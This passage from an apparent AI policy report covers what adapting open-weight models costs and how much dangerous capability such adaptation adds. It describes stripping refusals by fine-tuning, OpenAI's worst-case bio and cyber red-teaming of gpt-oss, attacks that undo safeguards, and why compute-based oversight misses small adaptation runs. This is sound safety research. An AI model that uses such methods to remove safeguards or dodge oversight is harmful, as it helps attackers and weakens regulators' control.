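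Sky-T1 also used distilled data, from QwQ-32B-preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. *R2-Write*, a project on long-form writing, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help build its training data. *R2-Write* (2026) lists this cost separately from the chip time, with $81 for writing scoring guides and $52 for a model that judged drafts. Supervised fine-tuning on the distilled data took 40 A100-hours, and RL took 580. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised Qwen3 8B's score on HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, from 71.8 to 80.3. RL then raised it to 82.0.

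DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did the same thing on a larger scale with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of about 805,000 training examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. For the reasoning problems, which made up about three quarters of the set, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several answers to each and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek used the set to train R1 and to make smaller distilled models. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME, far above s1.

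Training a model of this size for one pass through 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three days on one H100 node. DeepSeek's RL training took the equivalent of about two node-years. A developer with one server could therefore repeat the distillation in a reasonable time, but not the training that produced the teacher model.

### Large post-training runs

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) and its supplementary material give the cost of that work. DeepSeek ran RL on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. It spent 198 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only with RL, and 80 hours on R1. Creating the supervised data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to the widely reported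 $294,000.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions and was rewarded for correct answers and for using the right format. The training used no examples of human reasoning.

A small cluster of 64 H100s would need 96 days for the same number of chip-hours. Memory would be a more immediate problem. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter needs 10.7 TB, about twice what the cluster's eight nodes hold. Five B300 nodes could just hold this, but would have no room for activations or a second copy of the model to generate answers.

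The RL nevertheless used much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about $5.3 million. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute. It adds that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

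Khatri and colleagues also studied what a developer gains from more RL compute. Their experiments used over 400,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA GB200s, including one run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the model's success rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the second 50,000.

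Different methods had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that outperformed others with little compute fell behind with more, so a ranking based on short runs may mislead a developer who plans a long one. The 100,000-chip-hour run also shows that long RL training does not always require a large cluster. The model was small enough to fit on one server, and 64 GB200s would complete that many chip-hours in 65 days.

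Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 is a more typical attempt to build a competitive model from someone else's. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. For two months, including trial runs, they used 512 H200s in 64 nodes connected by 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand. The model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its LiveCodeBench score was 8% better than that of Z.ai's own post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air.

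The first stage of supervised fine-tuning used public datasets totalling 217 billion tokens, with reasoning generated by a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Training on them once takes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating that many tokens would take roughly the same amount of compute as training on them. Prime Intellect did not have to generate the data because other organisations had already published it.

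For RL, Senghaas and colleagues used 16 nodes for training and 44 for generating answers. Each step used 4,096 answers of up to 65,536 tokens and took about 25 minutes. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 64 H200s would need just over three hours per step, or 13 days for 100 steps. Full fine-tuning of a 106-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of two H200 nodes, so the large cluster mainly saved time.

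Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, probably used much more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2 with the same 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Cursor then ran RL on programming tasks and updated every parameter. It did the continued pretraining on NVIDIA B300s. The RL run used AI chips in three regions. It also used ordinary processors in four, because each attempt at a task needed its own virtual computer for editing and running code.

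Cursor reportedly used more compute on these two phases than had gone into the base model. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before developing it into K2.5. If the report is correct, Cursor used at least 30 H100 node-years of compute. Eight H100 nodes would need almost four years to do that much computation, and they would not have enough memory for full fine-tuning of the model.

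| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | – | 50.8% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9% | 66.5% | 76.8% |

All three tests measure software work. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and which resembles the tasks Cursor used for RL. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores less than a point higher than Moonshot AI reported for the base model. The improvement on Terminal-Bench, a public test, is better evidence that the extra training made the model more capable overall.

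Cursor's results also bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis. If RL only made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, its average score would rise, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts would not. Both rose in Cursor's run, and the company concludes that RL led the model to correct solutions it had not been finding before. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* takes the opposite view, summed up in its subtitle, "It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". Both conclusions could be right, since Cursor's run followed heavy training on new code and was probably far larger than the runs the paper compares.

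### Reinforcement learning over slow links

In RL, generating answers and training on them require very different networks. Machines that generate answers do not have to communicate with each other, because each answer is independent. They need an up-to-date copy of the model at each step, and they send back text, which takes up little space. The machines that update the model have to combine their gradients, so they need faster connections.

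Prime Intellect tested this division with INTELLECT-2 in 2025. It used RL to train QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that had already gone through RL (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). A central cluster updated the model, and volunteers around the world generated answers on whatever chips they had. Relay servers sent each new version of the model to the volunteers.

The 62 GB of parameters took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the machines, at about 590 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of the network speed threshold in Executive Order 14110. By contrast, 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each take up less than 200 MB.

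To avoid idle time, Jaghouar and colleagues had volunteers generate more answers while the central cluster trained on the previous set. The volunteers used a version of the model that was up to two steps old. Answers from a slightly outdated model are still useful because the grader can check them and the training method can adjust for the difference between versions. In the main run, volunteers needed about 29 minutes after each broadcast to return enough checked answers, and a training step took about 21 minutes. In smaller tests, training worked as well with a delay of up to four steps as with none.

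Generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so around four fifths of the work ran on the scattered machines. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow as models take on harder problems, because models will generate more failed attempts for each useful success.

The run succeeded technically but did not improve the model much. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 64.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 64.8%. Its instruction-following score fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the RL that QwQ-32B had already received. They also found QwQ-32B less stable to train than a similar model without prior RL, and all their smaller trial runs eventually collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that slow links can support RL on a 32-billion-parameter model, but weak evidence about how much such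 a run can improve a model.

Cursor used a similar arrangement for a model 30 times as large. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and generation clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. RL changes the parameters so little in one step that the compressed difference was only a few gigabytes, even though Cursor updated the full model. At INTELLECT-2's transfer speed, five gigabytes would arrive in just over a minute. LoRA could reduce the traffic further. A rank-16 adapter for QwQ-32B would be about 270 MB and could arrive in four seconds at the same speed.

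The delay has to be limited, so Senghaas and colleagues discarded any answer generated across more than eight versions of the model. The training and generation software also have to calculate nearly the same probabilities for each token. This is difficult in a mixture-of-experts model, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Cursor's generation software therefore recorded which experts it had used, and the training software used the same ones.

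Jaghouar and colleagues needed extra checks because they could not trust the volunteers, who might have run a model that needed less compute or sent in false results. A developer who rents all the machines could omit most of these checks. The training cluster would still be in one place. It can be small for a 32-billion-parameter model, because full fine-tuning needs about 525 GB of memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state, which is less than one H100 node has.

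### Comparing reported costs

The table compares the main runs. The compute estimates are chip-hours multiplied by 40% of each chip's maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, except for Composer 2, where the estimate comes from the reported comparison with the base model. The estimates for RL runs are probably too high, because chips run much further below their maximum speed when they generate answers. A dash means no reliable figure is available for the comparison.

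| Run and base model | Method | Chips and network | Chip-hours | Reported cost | Compute | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, Qwen2.5 32B | Supervised | 16 H100s | 7 | Tens of dollars | 10¹⁹ FLOP | AIME 26.7% to 56.7% |
| Sky-T1, Qwen2.5 32B | Supervised | 8 H100s | 152 | $450 | 2 × 10²⁰ | AIME 26.7% to 43.3% |
| R2-Write, Qwen3 8B | Supervised and RL | A100s | 620 | – | 3 × 10²⁰ | HelloBench 71.8 to 82.0 |
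| DeepScaleR, 1.5B model | RL | A100s | 3,800 | $4,500 | 2 × 10²¹ | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | RL and supervised | 512 H800s | 147,000 | $294,000 | 2 × 10²³ | AIME 15.6% to 77.9% (R1-Zero) |
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run, 8B model | RL | GB200s | 100,000 | – | 3 × 10²³ | – |
| INTELLECT-2, QwQ-32B | RL | Central cluster and volunteers, 0.6 Gbit/s | – | – | – | AIME 76.6% to 78.8% |
| INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air | Supervised and RL | 512 H200s, 400 Gbit/s | Up to 740,000 | – | Up to 10²⁴ | AIME 90.8% after |
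| Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining and RL | B300s and others, several regions | – | – | Over 3 × 10²⁴, if the report is correct | CursorBench 36.0% to 61.3% |

These costs do not all cover the same things. The figure for INTELLECT-3 includes trial runs, while those for s1 and Sky-T1 cover only the final training. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used less than a quarter of their study's total chip time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* estimated the chip-hours for one well-known project from its published settings because the developers had not reported how long training took.

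News outlets have repeated DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, which covers only part of the model's cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes 80 hours of training on 512 chips, but those hours account for less than a third of the sum. The figure excludes the cost of the base model, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out. It also excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using A100s. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly criticizes the roughly $6 million quoted for DeepSeek-V3 because it covers only the chip time for pretraining. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

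Developers also have much more reason to publicise a cheap success than a cheap failure. The published runs therefore show what is possible, but not how often a small team that tries will succeed. The size of this bias depends on who is doing the training. Someone developing a new method has to pay for the failed experiments too, but a team that copies a published method, with its data and settings, can avoid most of them, so the cost of its final run is a fair estimate of its total cost.

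Secrecy can distort the record in the other direction. Companies may keep their best methods to themselves, and anyone who adapts a model for an illegal purpose is unlikely to publish the details.

### Adapted models in circulation

Adaptation is already very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million original and adapted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and traced family trees linking fine-tuned models to their base models. Some base models have many descendants over several generations, while others have few or none.

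Model descriptions become less informative over successive generations of adapted models. They tend to get shorter, and developers rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also tend to become more permissive, which is surprising because a base model's licence may restrict how others can license their modified versions.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measures adaptation by downloads instead of the number of models. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pretraining for 16% and quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, for 4%. Models modified two or more times made up 7%.

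The share that used adapters is harder to establish. For the second round of modification, *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives 7% for further pretraining, 5% for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA), and 4% for other fine-tuning. These figures total 16%, so they cannot all be shares of total downloads if only 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of modification. Any such count probably also misses some uses of LoRA, because a developer can merge an adapter into the base model and upload the result as an ordinary fine-tuned model.

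Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Automated systems may download the same model many times, and a company that adapts a model for its own use may never upload it.

Some developers do not need any AI chips of their own. Cursor had Fireworks AI generate the answers for Composer 2's RL, and other companies host the whole adaptation run. Thinking Machines Lab announced one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. The customer supplies the data and writes the program that controls the training, and the company runs the computation on its own cluster. Tinker uses LoRA, so many customers' runs can share the same chips. A customer can download the finished adapter, which appears on Hugging Face only if the customer uploads it.

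## Experiments on how much dangerous capability adaptation can add

Adaptation can remove a model's refusals and make it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. There is much less evidence that it can give a model dangerous abilities its base model lacks. When OpenAI tried to make one of its open-weight models as dangerous as possible, the model gained little in cybersecurity. Most of its gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting it search the web. The choice of base model may matter more, because the best open-weight models are now only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

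### Refusals, existing ability and new ability

A model may do better on a dangerous task after adaptation for three reasons. It may already have had the ability, but its developer had trained it to refuse. It may have succeeded only occasionally, or only with the right prompt or tools, and adaptation made it succeed more often. Or it may have lacked the knowledge or skill, and the new training supplied it. A test score alone cannot distinguish these reasons, because a model that refuses every question scores zero, just like a model that knows nothing.

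Modest fine-tuning has repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models, though sometimes there is little to remove. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that it met hardly any resistance when it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 also helped with hacking tasks in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An attacker's gain from removing refusals therefore depends on what the model can already do or can learn to do.

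### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe removing the model's refusals and then using RL to train one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to answer questions using a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text.

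OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. A model rated High in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

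| Biology test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
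| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing problems in unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher, as was gpt-oss before this training |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

Refusals can hide much of a model's capability. On the Gryphon test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. They also built a dataset to teach the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, because it was furthest behind experts at that task. The model still fell short of the experts after training, so this attempt to add a missing skill was at best a partial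 success.

The cybersecurity version improved only slightly on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these skills, which may explain why more practice on hacking puzzles helped so little.

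OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a strong technical team and a chip budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own RL software, so the experiment did not show what a small cluster can do. At $2 per chip-hour, even $1 million would pay for 500,000 chip-hours, which would take a 64-chip cluster almost 11 months. Full fine-tuning needs about 1.9 TB of memory, so the model would fit on just two B200 nodes, which have 2.9 TB. But an attacker with only those nodes would have had far less compute than OpenAI, and probably worse data and software, so the modest results suggest that such an attacker could not have added much dangerous capability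 to gpt-oss in 2025.

The results do not set a firm upper limit, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a determined attacker might improve on their methods. Their training sets were small and had no examples of newly discovered vulnerabilities in real software, and their tools were simple. They also did not try further pretraining on biology texts, which might have added knowledge that RL could not.

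Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so their results don't show how dangerous someone could have made Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-R1 with the same training. The results do support OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

### Gaps left by filtered pretraining data

To test whether adaptation can add missing knowledge, researchers need a model that they know lacks it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made such models by pretraining them from scratch on filtered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter looked for documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Its strictest version removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small language model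 to classify some of the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test that covers subjects related to biological weapons without asking for dangerous information. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, since picking the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the full test. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not show them all the choices together. They scored about the same as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

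O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text from the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred. The filtered models also did not regain the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. The filtered models did worse against an attack that altered their internal activations directly. This attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not on the version that hid the other choices.

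Each fine-tuning attack used very little hardware, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. It needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an H100 node running at 40% of its maximum speed could do in roughly an hour. In a year, the same node could do about 8,000 times as much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

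They think good data may be harder to obtain than compute. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and cover relatively harmless material, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect. An attacker with one server but no suitable data could not use most of the 8,000-fold increase. The model's capacity is unlikely to be the limit, because at about 2 bits per parameter, 6.9 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, far more than the training text contained.

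Filtering the pretraining data failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract. If an attacker can find the information with a web search, however, the model may add little to what they could learn by reading it themselves.

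OpenAI had also filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that this halving had no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Half of a large body of biology text may still teach most of the same facts, so filtering must apparently be thorough to leave a real gap in a model's knowledge.

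In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that cannot follow instructions well or carry out long tasks. They measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or do laboratory work. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, that a model can pick up from many sources.

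### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL can add ability or only bring out what the base model already has. They have mostly studied mathematics and programming. Like Cursor's test of Composer 2, their experiments usually give a model many attempts at the same problem. If it has a chance p of solving the problem each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

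pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts (k) grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

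Some of the base models' extra successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solution the RL-trained models used, and concluded that RL had made those solutions more frequent without creating new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, however, could add ways of reasoning that the student model had not shown before.

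Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this drop in pass@k can hide real gains. RL training typically gives the model only 8 attempts at each problem. Even one success in 8 suggests a success rate of 1/8 per attempt, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably improve pass@256. But the extra training keeps shifting the model towards the solutions it already uses most, so it may lose rarer ones that it needs for other problems.

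Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two difficult tests changed as follows:

| Attempts | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| 256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

During the same run, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it became unable to solve a larger number that the base model could. When Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems the model had just failed in all 8 attempts, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the decline comes partly from the way developers usually run RL.

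This result is weaker evidence that RL created new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, and no finite number of attempts can rule this out completely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why both sides may be partly right. It argues that RL improves simple steps the model can already do and combines them into solutions that the base model did not produce. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. For most practical purposes this is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step.

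Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour that RL built from scratch. However, the base model may still have been able to solve the same problems in another way.

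A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that what RL adds depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. RL mainly makes success more reliable where the base model often succeeds, and may produce new behaviour where it only just fails. If the base model never produces a correct answer, standard RL has nothing to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems in a curriculum to get past the base model's limits. But a curriculum is unlikely to supply arbitrary facts, such as the secret codes that RL failed to teach in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

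For dangerous tasks, making an existing ability more reliable can matter as much as adding a new one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching for flaws in publicly available code could fail that many times unnoticed, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network could not. Training that reduced 367 attempts to five would make the model much more useful to that attacker, even if the base model could already solve all of those challenges.

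### Gains measured in training compute

Before this dispute began, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common way to compare improvements made after pretraining. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C does as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, then

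compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for fine-tuning and for cheaper enhancements, such as better prompts, access to tools, and software that picks the best of several answers. They compared each enhancement with the effect of using more training compute. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance as much as five times the training compute would have. Most of the enhancements had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

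At those figures, a developer who spent 1% of the original compute on fine-tuning could get an improvement that would otherwise take another 400%. But the gain applies only to a particular benchmark. Teaching a model to use a web browser may greatly improve its answers to factual questions and do nothing for its arithmetic. The measure also does not distinguish new ability from existing ability that the enhancement brought out.

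Davidson and colleagues also made their estimates in 2023, when developers did much less training after pretraining. gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL, so OpenAI's extra training had less unused ability to bring out. The 1% figure is too low for large adaptation runs such as those for R1-Zero and Composer 2.

### The lag between open-weight and closed models

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on the base model, and base models are improving quickly. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores are from its May 2026 data:

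| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

OpenAI's worst-case training did not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level on most of its biology and hacking tests. Five months after gpt-oss was released, anyone could download a model with about the same general score as o3. The margins of error are several points wide, and a general score may not reflect ability in biology or hacking. Even so, someone who waited for Kimi K2.6 would have started with a model that scored almost 11 points higher than gpt-oss, without doing any training.

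In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. The difference between the two estimates is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

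The lag in cybersecurity may be longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026 and estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. Its estimate for open-weight models released from January to September 2025 was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

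The two models did less well in a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for cybersecurity even at its release. V4-Pro therefore probably lags the best closed models by more than seven months on this kind of task.

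AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated what both models can do, because it did not fine-tune them or try hard to get the best results from them. It also warns that the figures may not predict when open-weight models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those models made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had measured. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

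In an estimate dated October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. This is near the top of AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July.

Even with a lag of several months, open-weight models have serious abilities. Later in October, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

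## What small-scale adaptation means for oversight

Oversight based on cluster size and network speed can still help governments find the pretraining of new frontier models. It helps little once a capable model's weights are public or stolen, because people can then adapt the model on hardware too small to attract attention. Rules based on training compute have much the same gap. Most alternatives apply at a different point, such as the developer's tests before release or the cloud company's checks on its customers, and all of them miss some adaptation.

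### The inference after a release or theft

Interconnect-based oversight rests on the assumption that dangerous capability needs large training runs. That assumption no longer holds once capable weights are released, because everyone else can start from them without repeating the large run that produced them.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the barrier that a release removes. In their model, a developer who spends i dollars on training compute gets a model with performance

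p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. A developer with a small budget normally has to wait for these improvements before reaching a given level of performance, but someone who downloads a released model gets its performance immediately, without paying to train it.

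Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which puts off many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a motivated person can still find a copy stored elsewhere. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The chips needed for pretraining are a similar bottleneck, but sharing a file of weights has none.

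Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect for the thief as an open release, and closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025.

Oversight based on cluster size and interconnect still works fairly well for pretraining, because frontier runs need thousands of chips that exchange gradients quickly. Pilz and colleagues give another reason to keep watching these runs. Cheaper training lets small developers match older capabilities, but it also lets the largest developers get more from their budgets. New dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in models from the developers who spend the most on compute.

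*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, separates two goals that call for different policies. One is to know who is building the most capable AI, which she calls a frontier target. The other is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. She thinks export controls on chips could limit how many developers build world-class clusters, but considers them useless against someone "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement".

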